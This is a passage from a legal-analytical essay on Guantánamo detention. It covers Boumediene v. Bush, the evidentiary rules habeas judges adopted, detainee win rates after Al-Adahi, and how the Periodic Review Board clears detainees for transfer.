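While both rulings were on appeal, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005 (DTA). It barred courts from hearing habeas petitions from foreigners whom the Defense Department held at Guantánamo. Instead, detainees could appeal a CSRT's decision to the D.C. Circuit, which could review whether the panel had followed the Pentagon's procedures and whether those procedures were lawful. Senator Jon Kyl, who supported the act, described this as "a very limited judicial review".

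The next case involved Salim Hamdan, bin Laden's driver, who faced trial at Guantánamo. Gillman, Graber and Whittington report in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the President declared him eligible for trial by military commission more than a year after he arrived, and that another year passed before the government charged him with conspiracy. He argued that neither Congress nor the law of war permitted a commission to try him for that offence. The government asked the Supreme Court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Detainee Treatment Act (DTA) had removed the Court's jurisdiction.

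In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), five of the eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Detainee Treatment Act's ban on habeas petitions did not cover petitions filed before the Act, including Hamdan's. They inferred this because Congress had said that the Act's new appeals to the D.C. Circuit applied to pending cases, but had not said the same about the ban. They also held that the military commissions violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions. A lower court had objected that the commissions could convict a man on evidence he would never see or hear.

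Four of the justices in the majority pointed out that the President could ask Congress for the authority he wanted. He did, and Congress passed the Military Commissions Act (MCA) in the autumn of 2006. The Act authorised new commissions and barred habeas petitions from any foreigner whom the United States had determined to be an enemy combatant or who was awaiting that decision, wherever they were held. Congress closed the gap identified in *Hamdan* by applying the bar "to all cases, without exception", including pending ones.

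### Boumediene v. Bush (2008)

Lakhdar Boumediene was born in Algeria and became a Bosnian citizen in the 1990s. Bosnian police arrested him and five other men in 2001 on suspicion of terrorism. Gillman, Graber and Whittington write in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2013) that Bosnia's Supreme Court ordered the men's release for lack of evidence, and police handed them to the United States the same night. Combatant Status Review Tribunals (CSRTs) later classified the six men as enemy combatants.

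The D.C. Circuit held that the MCA had ended the detainees' cases and that the Constitution gave them no right to habeas corpus. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), all sides had to accept that the habeas statute no longer helped the detainees, because Congress had explicitly excluded them. The detainees could therefore win only if the Constitution protected them. Its Suspension Clause lets the government suspend habeas corpus only in a rebellion or invasion, when public safety requires it, and Congress had not claimed to be suspending it.

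Justice Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, first considered whether the Suspension Clause applies to foreigners at Guantánamo. Both sides relied on old English cases about where habeas corpus applied, but he found the history inconclusive. He accepted that Cuba was the legal sovereign. But he reasoned that if legal sovereignty decided whether the clause applied, the government could transfer formal sovereignty over a territory to another country, lease the land back with total control, and govern it free of the Constitution. Kennedy wrote that the political branches do not have the power "to switch the Constitution on or off at will".

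Justice Kennedy replaced the sovereignty rule with a functional test based on practical circumstances rather than legal title. The test has at least three factors, which he used to compare Guantánamo with *Eisentrager*.

| Factor | Landsberg Prison in 1950 | Guantánamo in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The prisoner's citizenship and status, and how good the process for deciding that status was | Enemy nationals, convicted at a trial with defence lawyers and cross-examination | Foreigners who denied being enemy combatants and had only a CSRT hearing |
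| Where the capture and detention took place | Captured in China; held in a prison under joint Allied authority during a temporary occupation | Captured abroad; held on a base under complete and indefinite American control |
| Practical obstacles to a hearing | The army was governing 18 million people in a defeated country and feared guerrilla attacks | A secure base far from the fighting; some cost and distraction for the military |

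Justice Kennedy conceded that detention outside US sovereign territory counted against the detainees, but he concluded that the Suspension Clause had full effect at Guantánamo. This was the first time the Court had extended constitutional rights to foreigners detained on land where another country was sovereign.

### Scalia's dissent on the reach of the Constitution

Scalia thought *Eisentrager* had already decided the matter. Jackson had stressed that the Germans were outside American territory, and Scalia read his remarks about ships and rations as reasons for a territorial rule, not as a test to apply case by case. He added that if the history was as uncertain as Kennedy admitted, the Court had no basis for striking down an Act of Congress. He also pointed out that the United States had held more than 400,000 prisoners of war on American soil during the Second World War, and none had received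 a habeas hearing to validate his detention.

The majority answered that *Eisentrager* mentioned territorial sovereignty only twice, devoted far more space to practical difficulties, and would contradict several other cases if read as Scalia proposed. Scalia's reading of Jackson's opinion is at least as natural. Kennedy's better argument is that habeas corpus exists to restrain the executive, and a rule that lets the executive avoid that restraint by choosing where to build a prison defeats its purpose. The comparison with prisoners of war is also weaker than it looks, because uniformed soldiers seldom deny being soldiers, whereas the men at Guantánamo said the military had mistaken them for fighters.

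The functional test still leaves governments an incentive to hold detainees where courts are less likely to intervene. Kennedy said that the government's argument would carry more weight if the prison were in an active theatre of war. The D.C. Circuit relied on that distinction in 2010 when it refused habeas corpus to three foreigners held at Bagram air base in Afghanistan, although they said they had been captured in other countries.

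Scalia also predicted that the ruling would "almost certainly cause more Americans to be killed", because judges would release dangerous men. He cited reports that at least 30 former detainees had gone back to fighting. The military itself had released those men, so the reports show that it is hard to tell which detainees are dangerous, but not that judges would be worse at it than the military.

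### Could the appeal replace habeas corpus?

Congress may replace habeas corpus with an adequate substitute, so the right to habeas corpus did not settle the case. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a substitute must give the prisoner a meaningful opportunity to show that his detention rests on an error of law, and that the reviewing court must be able to order his release. If an executive panel made the original decision, the court must also have some power to assess whether the evidence was sufficient and to hear favourable evidence that the panel had not considered.

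Kennedy was willing to assume that the DTA implicitly allowed the D.C. Circuit to order release and to rule on the President's legal authority. But he could not read it as allowing the court to consider evidence that came to light after the CSRT hearing. Mohamed Nechla, one of the men from Bosnia, had asked his panel to contact his employer, who he said would confirm that he had no link to al-Qaeda. The panel agreed that the testimony would be relevant but found that the employer was not reasonably available. Nechla's lawyers later said the employer was available, but under the DTA the appeals court could not have considered his testimony. Kennedy therefore concluded that the appeal was an inadequate substitute for habeas and that the MCA's ban on habeas petitions was unconstitutional.

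Chief Justice Roberts, in the main dissent on this point, called the DTA system the most generous that the United States had ever given to foreigners it held as enemy combatants. He argued that O'Connor had suggested in *Hamdi* that a military tribunal could give even a citizen an adequate hearing, and that foreigners could hardly be entitled to more. Roberts also thought the ruling premature because none of these detainees had used the new appeal, in which the D.C. Circuit could have ordered a new CSRT for a detainee with new evidence.

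The majority replied that habeas corpus had remained available to Hamdi, so O'Connor had no occasion to decide what could replace it. It also noted that a detainee could not insist on a new CSRT, because the Deputy Secretary of Defense decided whether to convene one and no court could review that decision. The first detainees to use the new appeal had already waited more than two years, and the D.C. Circuit had not decided any case on its merits. Justice Souter, concurring, added that some of the prisoners had been locked up for six years.

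The facts supported the majority on delay. Roberts was more persuasive when he objected that it had rejected one set of procedures without describing another. He predicted that judges would end up with a system much like the DTA's, and said the detainees had won only "the prospect of further litigation". He was wrong about some of them, because five months later Judge Leon, who had dismissed their cases in 2005, ordered the release of Boumediene, Nechla and three of the other men from Bosnia.

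### What the justices left open

In *Boumediene*, the Court did not rule that any prisoner's detention was unlawful. It allowed the Combatant Status Review Tribunals to continue, and said judges should normally let a tribunal classify a new prisoner before hearing his petition. The Court also did not consider whether detainees could use habeas corpus to challenge their treatment in custody.

The justices also left the standard of proof open. Kennedy wrote only that the extent of the showing required of the government was "a matter to be determined". A judge could have required clear and convincing evidence, a preponderance of the evidence, or only some evidence supporting the military's decision.

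The rules of evidence were also unsettled. Kennedy had criticised the CSRTs for accepting almost unlimited hearsay, but did not say how much a judge could accept. He expected the district court to protect intelligence sources "to the greatest extent possible", without explaining how a detainee could then answer secret allegations. Roberts asked whether detainees could call serving soldiers as witnesses and how much weight a CSRT's findings deserved, but the majority answered neither question.

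The Court also did not define whom the President could detain. It was unclear whether the AUMF covered a man who cooked for a Taliban unit, or one who gave money to a charity that passed it to al-Qaeda. Congress affirmed a definition in December 2011, but it never set a standard of proof or rules of evidence for these hearings, so the judges in Washington had to develop both as they decided the cases.

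## How American judges weighed intelligence reports

After *Boumediene*, the judges in Washington had more than 100 habeas cases to decide and no agreed procedure for hearing them. On 6 November 2008, Judge Thomas Hogan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set one in a Case Management Order, issued in *In re Guantanamo Bay Detainee Litigation* (2008). The order specified what the government had to prove and which documents each side could see. Judges could vary it in individual cases, and over the next three years the D.C. Circuit added its own rules, most of which helped the government.

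### One petition from filing to judgment

Abdulsalam al-Hela, a Yemeni tribal leader and businessman, disappeared on a trip to Cairo in September 2002 and arrived at Guantánamo two years later. He filed a habeas petition in 2005. The D.C. Circuit's *Al-Hela v. Biden* (2023) describes in unusual detail how the courts handled the petition.

The government begins with a factual return, a written account of why it is holding the detainee, with exhibits. Al-Hela's came in late 2010 and had 63 exhibits. The government must also hand over exculpatory evidence, meaning anything reasonably available that would materially undermine its case. In December 2008, after the government objected to the order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia defined "reasonably available" as material that government lawyers had reviewed while preparing the return for any detainee, plus whatever else they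 found during the litigation, so they did not have to search every agency's files. The trial judge in *Al-Adahi v. Obama* described a Hobson's choice between a search of the whole government and a prompt hearing, and thought *Boumediene* required the prompt hearing. A report clearing a detainee could therefore go undisclosed because none of these lawyers had seen it.

Much of the evidence against al-Hela was classified. His lawyers could read most of it because they had security clearances, but they could not share it with him. He received a broad, unclassified summary of most of the allegations and asked for more detail so that he could answer them. The judge refused in 2016, accepting that further disclosure would reveal intelligence sources and methods.

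Cleared counsel gave al-Hela much more protection than the CSRTs had, because someone loyal to him could read the secret file and look for contradictions. A British special advocate also reads the secret file but is not the suspect's own lawyer. However, cleared counsel who read that an informant saw their client in a particular house on a particular night cannot ask him where he was. The main exception was for al-Hela's own past statements, which his lawyers could ask permission to show him.

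Some documents went to the judge alone. Al-Hela's lawyers had Secret clearances, and the government asked to withhold Top Secret evidence from them entirely. Over many months of closed hearings, the judge refused many of these requests, made officials justify each redaction and ordered them to write substitutes that the lawyers could read. Several times the government stopped relying on a document rather than comply. The judge still saw a handful of documents that no one on al-Hela's side saw. According to the government's lawyer, the judge relied on them four times, always to assess a source's credibility, and found the source credible three times.

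The detainee answers the return in a document called a traverse. If the papers leave important facts in dispute, the judge holds a hearing, where the government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. Al-Hela was the only live witness at his hearing. In January 2019, more than 13 years after he filed his petition, the judge ruled for the government, finding that al-Hela had helped Islamic extremists to travel and had supported bombings by a Yemeni armed group.

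### Hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts, such as a report of what an informant told an intelligence officer. Criminal courts exclude most of it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Hogan's order let judges admit hearsay if the side offering it showed that it was reliable and that other evidence would be too burdensome to produce or would endanger national security.

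The D.C. Circuit's *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010) made it easier to admit intelligence reports as evidence. Ghaleb al-Bihani, a Yemeni, had cooked for the 55th Arab Brigade, a unit that fought alongside the Taliban and had al-Qaeda members in its command. He carried a rifle but never fired it in combat. The court held that the military could detain him, and it approved the preponderance standard and the use of hearsay against him. Since then judges have routinely admitted hearsay and argued about how much weight to give it.

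It was fairly easy to relax the rule in Al-Bihani's case because the trial judge had relied mainly on Al-Bihani's own admissions to interrogators. Al-Bihani could dispute them in court, and the judge had set aside those he later withdrew. An unnamed informant's statement is much harder to test. The D.C. Circuit set a minimum standard for such evidence in June 2008, when it rejected the case against Huzaifa Parhat, a member of China's Uighur minority. The file consisted of bare assertions from anonymous sources, and a judge had no way to assess their reliability. A more detailed report can meet that standard even if the detainee doesn't know its source.

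### Taking the evidence together

Mohammed al-Adahi, a Yemeni security guard, took six months' leave in the summer of 2001 and went to Afghanistan. He met bin Laden there, stayed in an al-Qaeda guesthouse and attended a training camp, but its leaders expelled him within ten days. The trial judge went through these facts, found that none of them proved al-Adahi was part of al-Qaeda, and granted his petition in August 2009.

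In July 2010 the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision, the first time it had overturned a detainee's win, according to Georgetown Law's *Al Adahi v. Obama*. The appeals court said that the trial judge had required each piece of evidence to prove the case by itself, when he should have asked how likely membership was in view of all the evidence together. The court added that a false innocent explanation can be strong evidence of guilt. It also doubted that the Constitution required the government to meet the preponderance standard, but did not decide the point.

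The following year the court applied this method to Uthman, the Yemeni whom the United States sent to Oman in 2025. He had flown from Sana'a to Karachi, then taken a bus to Quetta and a taxi to a Taliban office before reaching Kandahar. Admitted al-Qaeda members had made much the same journey. In December 2001 he was captured near Tora Bora, where al-Qaeda was fighting American forces, with a group that included two confessed al-Qaeda members. A district judge granted his petition in February 2010, but the D.C. Circuit reversed in March 2011, finding that his innocent account required too many coincidences. It had already described a stay in an al-Qaeda guesthouse as powerful evidence of membership.

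A detainee's travel route is good evidence that he was an al-Qaeda recruit if most recruits took it and hardly any other visitors did, but it proves almost nothing if nearly every Yemeni who went to Afghanistan took it. In a later case Judge David Tatel suggested that a trial judge could reasonably have thought a detainee's route more like Interstate 95, the main highway of the American east coast, than "a lonely country road". He also raised the possibility that civilians had fled Afghanistan by the same route as the fighters. His colleagues replied that the record contained no evidence of this. But the government bore the burden of proof, so it should have had to show that the route was distinctive.

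### Three facts or one informant

A simple calculation shows why the rule in *Al-Adahi* is sound, and how it can mislead. Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge starts with a 20% chance that a man is a member of al-Qaeda. The odds are then 1 to 4. The government proves three facts about his route, his lodging and the place of his capture, each of them three times likelier if he is a member than if he is not. If the facts are independent, the judge multiplies the odds by three for each one:

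1:4 → 3:4 → 9:4 → 27:4

Odds of 27 to 4 are a probability of 27/31, or 87%, well above the preponderance standard. A judge who considered each fact alone would get odds of 3 to 4 every time, or 43%. If the judge then discarded each fact as insufficient, the man would win despite strong evidence against him. The D.C. Circuit found this mistake in al-Adahi's case.

Suppose all three facts come from one informant. If the informant lied or confused the man with someone else, all three are probably wrong. Together they should count as roughly one fact, which leaves the probability at 43%, and the government should lose. Real cases usually fall between these extremes, because a second report may partly confirm the first. But a judge has to know where each report came from to tell how much it adds, and sources are what the government most wants to hide. Al-Hela complained that many of the documents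 against him left out the speaker's name or repeated statements that had passed through several people.

Judges can recognize weak evidence. Judge Leon freed five of the men from Bosnia because the evidence that they had planned to fight in Afghanistan came from a single unnamed source.

### The presumption that officials record accurately

In the D.C. Circuit's *Latif v. Obama* (2011), the case depended on one intelligence report. Pakistani forces had seized Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, near the Afghan border in late 2001. According to the report, he told an interviewer that a man called Ibrahim had recruited him for jihad, and that the Taliban had trained him and sent him to the front line, where he "never fired a shot". Latif said the interviewer had misunderstood him or confused him with someone else. He said he had travelled to get treatment for a head injury from a 1994 car accident, and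 that Ibrahim was a charity worker who had offered to help.

The trial judge, Henry Kennedy, thought the report too unreliable to support detention. According to the report, Latif had once gone to Jordan with an injured friend for treatment of a hand, but his medical records showed that he had gone for treatment of his own head. No other evidence corroborated the incriminating parts of the report, and Kennedy found Latif's story plausible. He granted the petition in July 2010.

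The D.C. Circuit set that decision aside by two votes to one and told Kennedy to reconsider. Judge Janice Rogers Brown held that courts must apply a presumption of regularity to official intelligence reports. Judges must assume that the official identified the right speaker and summarised the words accurately, unless the detainee shows otherwise, but they need not assume that the speaker told the truth. Brookings' *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0* (2016) also separates the accuracy of a report from the truth of what the speaker said, and notes that the CSRTs had presumed both in the government's favour.

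The distinction protects a detainee accused by someone else, since he can still argue that the accuser lied. It did little for Latif because he was the speaker, he did not allege coercion, and everyone agreed that an accurate report would make his detention lawful. His whole defence was that the official had misreported his words, and the court required judges to presume that the official had reported them accurately.

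Brown had a good argument that this particular report was accurate. Latif later mentioned many of the same people in different roles. A Taliban commander in the report had nearly the same name as the imam in Latif's account, and the fighters' names matched those of men he described as religious teachers. Confusing "hand" with "head" is an easy mistake, but a muddled translation is unlikely to produce a recruiter, weapons training and a posting north of Kabul. These are reasons to believe this report after examining it, but they do not justify presuming that all such reports are accurate.

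Tatel argued in his dissent that courts presume tax receipts and court records are accurate because they know how officials produce them. The report on Latif came out of "the fog of war" and a secret process that judges knew almost nothing about. The district judges who had examined such reports closely had all refused to presume them accurate, and had found serious errors. In one case a typing mistake had led the government to insist for more than three years that a Kuwaiti detainee had manned an anti-aircraft gun. Tatel feared that judges would come close to holding that "whatever the government says must be treated as true", as SCOTUSblog's *Major win for U.S. on detainees* reported. Outsiders had trouble judging the dispute because the court had blacked out a quarter of Brown's opinion before releasing it.

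In al-Hela's case, the full appeals court later defended the presumption by arguing that, without it, soldiers, spies and diplomats from all over the world would have to come to court to vouch for their reports. This overstates the difficulty, because judges were already admitting such reports as hearsay without calling the writers, and could go on doing so while deciding for themselves how much to trust each one.

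The Supreme Court declined to hear Latif's case in June 2012. He died at Guantánamo that September, before Kennedy had reconsidered his petition.

### How often detainees won

In *No Hearing Habeas*, Denbeaux, Hafetz and colleagues (2012) compared district court decisions before and after the D.C. Circuit reversed al-Adahi's win. They covered 46 detainees and left out the Uighurs, whose cases the government had conceded. They also recorded how judges treated the four most common allegations: hostile acts, stays in guesthouses, attendance at training camps and suspicious travel.

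| | Before *Al-Adahi* | After *Al-Adahi* |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions granted | 20 of 34 (59%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Allegations accepted | 41 of 85 (48%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Allegations rejected | 34 of 85 (40%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| No clear finding | 10 of 85 (12%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |

The totals match the study's own case-by-case list, and the one later win was Latif's. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall. If the 21 wins had been scattered at random among the 46 cases, the last 12 would have included at most one win only about once in 400 tries. The fall also remains if the six men from Bosnia, whose cases one judge decided on one day, are left out. Detainees won 15 of the other 28 early cases.

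The early figure overstates how many detainees kept their wins on appeal. The D.C. Circuit reversed three of the first 20 grants, including al-Adahi's, and sent two more back for reconsideration. Fifteen still stood when the study appeared in May 2012.

The success rate may have fallen partly because the government had stronger cases against the later petitioners. It was sending home some of the men it had the least evidence against, and lawyers with the best cases had reason to press for early hearings. A judge who rejects fewer allegations may be deferring to the government or looking at better evidence. The study did not measure the strength of the evidence independently, and its lead author was Mark Denbeaux, the detainees' lawyer who had also led the CSRT study.

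The reversals are better evidence that the law mattered. Al-Adahi, Uthman and a third man, Hussein Almerfedi, won before a trial judge and lost on appeal, and the government did not need a stronger file to win the second time. But Denbeaux exaggerated when he said in a Seton Hall Law press release that judges were "effectively robo-signing habeas denials", since they accepted only 59% of the main allegations in the later cases. Stronger files and more deferential rules probably both contributed to the fall, but the study cannot show how much each contributed.

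### Winning without being released

By the autumn of 2008 the government had conceded that 17 of the Uighurs left out of the study could not be held as enemy combatants. But they feared torture in China, and the government had not found another country to take them. In October a district judge ordered the government to bring them to the United States and free them there.

The D.C. Circuit reversed that order in *Kiyemba v. Obama* (2009), reasoning that Congress and the President decide which foreigners may enter the country. A habeas judge could therefore rule that a man's detention was unlawful but could not order his release into the United States. The last three Uighurs left Guantánamo for Slovakia in December 2013, more than five years after the judge ordered their release.

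The *Kiyemba* ruling made release depend on diplomacy even for detainees who won their cases. The judges had a reasonable concern about immigration powers, but these men were not ordinary applicants for entry, because the United States had brought them to Guantánamo against their will. Some district judges, including the one who heard al-Hela's case, also took *Kiyemba* to mean that no detainee at the base had any right to due process. The D.C. Circuit corrected them in a decision summarised in Justia's *Qassim v. Trump* (2019). In *Kiyemba* it had held only that due process does not entitle a detainee who has won to enter the United States. It had not considered what due process might require at the hearing itself.

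### What the full court decided in *Al-Hela*

A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2020 that the constitutional guarantee of due process does not protect Guantánamo detainees. The full court threw out that ruling and reheard the due process claims of the detainee, al-Hela. In April 2023 the majority assumed, without deciding, that the guarantee applied to him, and held that his hearing had satisfied it. The remaining judges would have rejected his claims on the ground that he had no such right.

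Al-Hela argued that the government should have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, the standard the Supreme Court requires before a state confines someone to a psychiatric hospital. The higher standard exists because wrongful confinement usually harms the patient more than wrongful release harms the public. The majority replied that wrongly releasing an enemy combatant could be far more dangerous, so a detainee could fairly bear a nearly equal share of the risk of error. It also noted that army regulations use the preponderance standard to decide whether a captive is an enemy combatant.

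The risk that a bomb-maker released by mistake could kill many people is a weaker reason for the low standard of proof than it seems, because the same standard applies to a cook. The army regulations also suit decisions made soon after capture, when nobody knows whether the captivity will last for months or decades.

The majority found the secret evidence the hardest issue and called the question "close". It upheld the hearing because the judge had ordered many substitutes for withheld documents, relied little on documents that al-Hela's lawyers could not see, and checked the hearsay carefully. It doubted that less would have been enough. The court did not decide whether a judge may rely on documents withheld from lawyers who have the necessary clearance. A detainee whose judge took fewer precautions could therefore still bring a challenge.

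All the judges also agreed that the length of al-Hela's detention did not by itself make it unlawful. He had not argued that the conflict was over, and the majority left open what would follow if a war continued "essentially in name only".

The court sent one issue back to the district judge. In June 2021 the PRB had found that al-Hela's detention was no longer necessary to protect the United States from a significant threat, and he argued that this finding undermined the government's authority to hold him. The majority told the judge to consider first whether the AUMF, read in light of the law of war, still allowed the detention, and to turn to the Constitution only if it did. A ruling for al-Hela could have made a detainee's current danger relevant in court, at least for men the government had decided it no longer needed to hold.

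The question no longer matters for al-Hela, who left for Oman with al-Alwi in January 2025, but it still matters for Guled Hassan Duran, a Somali in American custody since March 2004. The CIA held him in secret for two and a half years before his transfer to Guantánamo. The government decided in July 2021 that it no longer needed to detain him, but he was still there in July 2026, according to Amnesty International's *Take Action on Guantánamo, Now Almost 25* (2026). His lawyers had filed a habeas petition in November 2016, and the court in Washington had still not decided it.

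## Review boards that judge continuing danger

The Periodic Review Board (PRB) found that the government no longer needed to detain Duran. The board does not decide whether a detention is lawful, which is the question in his habeas petition.

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13567* (2011), which created the board, requires members to refer anything they find that casts doubt on the legal basis for a detention to the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General. In *The Guantanamo Executive Order*, Abraham (2011), a retired army officer who had worked in the Pentagon's earlier review office, called the new process unnecessary because it avoided the fundamental question of whether a detention was lawful. The order leaves that question to the courts. But judges do not consider danger, so a detainee who did belong to al-Qaeda but no longer poses a threat can win his release only from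 the executive.

### The reviews before 2011

The Pentagon set up Administrative Review Boards in May 2004 to consider once a year whether each man's detention should continue. They shared many of the faults of the CSRTs. The legal charity Reprieve, whose lawyers represent detainees, points out that the military could use anything a detainee told his personal representative as a reason to keep holding him.

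About 530 of the 779 prisoners had left by January 2009, when President Obama ordered the prison to close within a year and set up a task force to review everyone still there. The Guantanamo Review Task Force's *Guantanamo Task Force Final Report 2010* (2010) describes how more than 60 analysts, agents and lawyers collected files from across the government. Senior officials from six agencies then had to agree unanimously on what to do with each of the 240 men under review.

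The Guantánamo reviewers approved a man for transfer if security measures in another country could sufficiently reduce any threat he posed. They referred him for prosecution if there was enough admissible evidence. They chose continued detention only if the threat was too great for a transfer, no court could try him, and the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) allowed the military to hold him. By January 2010 they had approved 126 men for transfer, referred 36 for prosecution and kept 48 in detention without charge. They put the other 30, all Yemenis, in "conditional" detention until Yemen became safer or another suitable place became available.

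Half of the 126 approvals repeated earlier decisions by the Bush administration or a judge that the men should leave. Approval did not mean that the officials thought a man was harmless. They approved only the 17 Uighurs for possible release without security measures.

The Guantanamo Review Task Force also found mistakes in the military's earlier assessments. Some contained allegations that the underlying document did not support, and others stated conclusions as certain when they came from uncorroborated reports. In a few cases, reliable information showed that a detainee was more dangerous than the military had thought. The task force linked roughly 10% of the 240 detainees it reviewed directly to plots against American targets. It described most of the rest as low-level foreign fighters.

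### How the Periodic Review Board works

The Periodic Review Board (PRB) took over the cases of uncharged men whom the task force had kept in detention or referred for prosecution. It has one senior official each from the Departments of State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, the Joint Staff, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Congress wrote the process into law in the defence act for 2012, according to Human Rights First's *Guantanamo Periodic Review Boards*.

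Guantánamo's Periodic Review Board decides whether the United States still needs to hold a man because he poses a "continuing significant threat" to its security. The Periodic Review Secretariat's *The Periodic Review Board* lists what members consider, including the intelligence file, any mitigating information, the detainee's physical and mental health, and the security assurances a receiving country might give. Members may not rely on information obtained by torture to justify detention. The executive order governing the reviews does not define a significant threat or set a standard of proof.

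The members decide by consensus. If they cannot agree, or if the head of one of the agencies asks for a review within 30 days, the agency heads review the case. This favours detention, because a single doubtful agency can delay a clearance. If each of six officials had a 90% chance of approving a harmless man's release, and they judged independently, all six would approve it only 53% of the time. In practice they read the same file and discuss it, so the effect is probably smaller.

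A military officer serves as the detainee's personal representative and, unlike the CSRT officers, must argue for the detainee and challenge the government's information. The representative and any private lawyer with clearance can normally read the secret file, but the government does not pay for the lawyer. The detainee gets an unclassified summary.

In the public part of a hearing, an official reads the summary aloud, then the representative and the lawyer read statements that the government has already checked. Reporters watch by video, and officials cut the feed if anyone departs from the script. In the closed session that follows, the six members question the detainee. The order lets him make an oral statement, but an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Man accused of ties to bin Laden has 20-year Guantanamo detention reviewed* (2026), states that detainees may not speak.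 Abu Zubaydah sat silently at the hearing it describes.

After a refusal, the board looks at the papers again every six months in a "file review". If a file review raises a significant question about the detention, the detainee gets a new hearing, called a "full review". Otherwise the order entitles him to a full review every three years. He has no right of appeal.

### Salman Rabei'i's two hearings

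Salman Rabei'i, a Yemeni, went before the board in July 2015. The government's profile described him as an al-Qaeda recruit who had stayed in the group's guesthouses, done basic and possibly advanced training, and been at bin Laden's mountain complex at Tora Bora, where he possibly fought. In May 2016, ten months after the hearing, the board decided against releasing him.

That July the government issued a shorter profile. It still claimed that Rabei'i had trained with al-Qaeda and possibly fought at Tora Bora, but it no longer mentioned the guesthouses, the advanced training or the mountain complex. In September a file review found a significant question about his detention. He had a second hearing on 1 November, and a month later the board cleared him, citing his "low level of involvement with fighting and minimal training". He went to Oman in January 2017.

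Reprieve presents the case as proof that the allegations shift without explanation. It exaggerates the change when it says the government first accused Rabei'i of being a high-level operative. The 2015 profile called him a recruit and his brother an operative. The main allegations hardly changed between the hearings, but the board gave them less weight. The board's published reasons do not explain why training that justified detention in May had become "minimal" by December.

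Critics who think the board is too lenient have made a similar complaint. The board refused Said Nashir, another Yemeni, in November 2016 and again in January 2017, then cleared him in October 2020. Judicial Watch's *DOD to Release Al Qaeda Operative with Ties to 9/11 Terrorist* quotes an earlier refusal that cited his lack of candour and continued support for jihad. The conservative group saw no explanation for the reversal. Nashir may have changed his views in prison, but the published decisions do not show whether he did.

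### Remorse for acts a detainee denies

The board usually starts from the government's account of what a detainee did. A detainee who accepts that account can show candour and regret, but one who denies it may seem dishonest or unrepentant even if he is telling the truth. This puts an innocent detainee in a worse position than a guilty one who has given up violence.

Confessing falsely is also risky. Reprieve says that what a detainee tells his personal representative is not legally privileged and that the government can use it in other proceedings. A habeas judge needs little more than an admission of membership to rule against him. A false confession might therefore improve an innocent detainee's chances before the board but lose his case in court.

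Reprieve's founder, Clive Stafford Smith, described a related problem in the case of Khalid Qassim. He said the board told him and Qassim that old allegations were irrelevant and that they should not look backwards, then cited those allegations when it refused to clear Qassim. This account comes from Qassim's own lawyer, but it fits a process in which a detainee's past matters a great deal and he has little chance to contest it.

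Good behaviour can also count against a detainee. Uthman ended his protests after the board told him that his release depended on it. In April 2018 the board refused him again, partly because it suspected that he was trying to obtain a transfer rather than showing "a genuine change in mindset". Officials are right to worry that prisoners will say what a board wants to hear, but a detainee cannot prove that he is safe if the board treats defiance as proof of danger and compliance as a possible pretence.

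Some men escaped this problem because the government itself had come to doubt the allegations. In 2016 the board cleared Abdul Zahir, an Afghan, after noting that the military had probably mistaken him for someone with ties to al-Qaeda weapons supplies. It also cleared Mustafa al-Shamiri, a Yemeni, after noting that the most damaging claims about him had been discredited. The board can therefore consider errors in the allegations, but Reprieve found no sign that detainees or their lawyers had any part in these reassessments.

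### Clearances under three presidents

The order required a first hearing for everyone within a year, but the first hearing took place in November 2013, 20 months late. In *The Full List of Guantánamo Prisoners Facing Periodic Review Boards*, which he updated until January 2024, Worthington (2015) records the result of each review. Of the 71 men originally eligible, five Afghans left in a prisoner exchange and two faced charges, so the board heard 64 cases.

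Guantánamo's Periodic Review Board cleared 31 men at their first hearing and refused to clear 33. The last of these decisions came in November 2016, when Just Security's *Initial GTMO PRB decisions now completed* counted 60 prisoners at the base. By the time Obama left office, the board had cleared seven of the 33 at a second hearing. The table combines Worthington's list with the later transfers.

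| President | Men the board cleared | How many of them left before his term ended |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, from November 2013 | 38 | 36 |
| Trump, 2017 to 2021 | 1 | 0 |
| Biden, 2021 to 2025 | 19 | 17 |

Nashir was the only prisoner cleared during Trump's first term. Shortly before taking office, Trump had written that there should be no further releases, but in a 2018 White House order he kept the reviews and extended them to any new prisoners. The 19 clearances under President Biden all came between May 2021 and September 2022.

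The board eventually cleared 58 of the 64 men. Prosecutors charged three of the others in January 2021, and the board has repeatedly refused to clear the last three. The task force had considered many of the 58 too dangerous to transfer, so officials' judgments of danger were much less settled than the label "forever prisoners" implied. The early refusals may still have been right, since the men were several years older when the board cleared them and some had changed their behaviour.

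### Reprieve's criticism and the case for the board

In a report from Trump's first term, Reprieve called the board a rigged system that mirrors the politics of whoever is president. All its members work for the executive, and so does everyone who can overrule them. Some Republicans explained the lack of clearances differently, saying that the safer men had already left.

The later record counts against that explanation. Officials from the same six agencies, applying the same test, cleared 19 of the remaining men within 17 months of the first clearance under Biden. At least nine detainees had boycotted their hearings in 2018 and 2019, which left the board with less evidence in their favour, but it also refused to clear men who took part. The pace of decisions also suggests political influence. Mohammed al-Ansi had his second hearing in the last weeks of the Obama administration and received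 a decision in three days. Omar al-Rammah had a hearing in February 2017, and the board took more than three and a half years to refuse him.

The best argument for the board is that it cleared men whom the courts would not free. Ghaleb al-Bihani, the cook, lost his appeal in 2010, but the board cleared him in 2014 and he went to Oman in January 2017. The board also cleared Uthman, al-Alwi, Ali and al-Hela after they lost in court.

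Reprieve wants the government to try the men it can charge and release the rest. Without such a policy, abolishing the board would have left most of these men with no realistic chance of release. An independent board with the power to order release would answer Reprieve's main criticism and preserve that chance, but it would need a new law. The present order gives detainees no rights they can enforce in court.

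### Why clearance does not mean release

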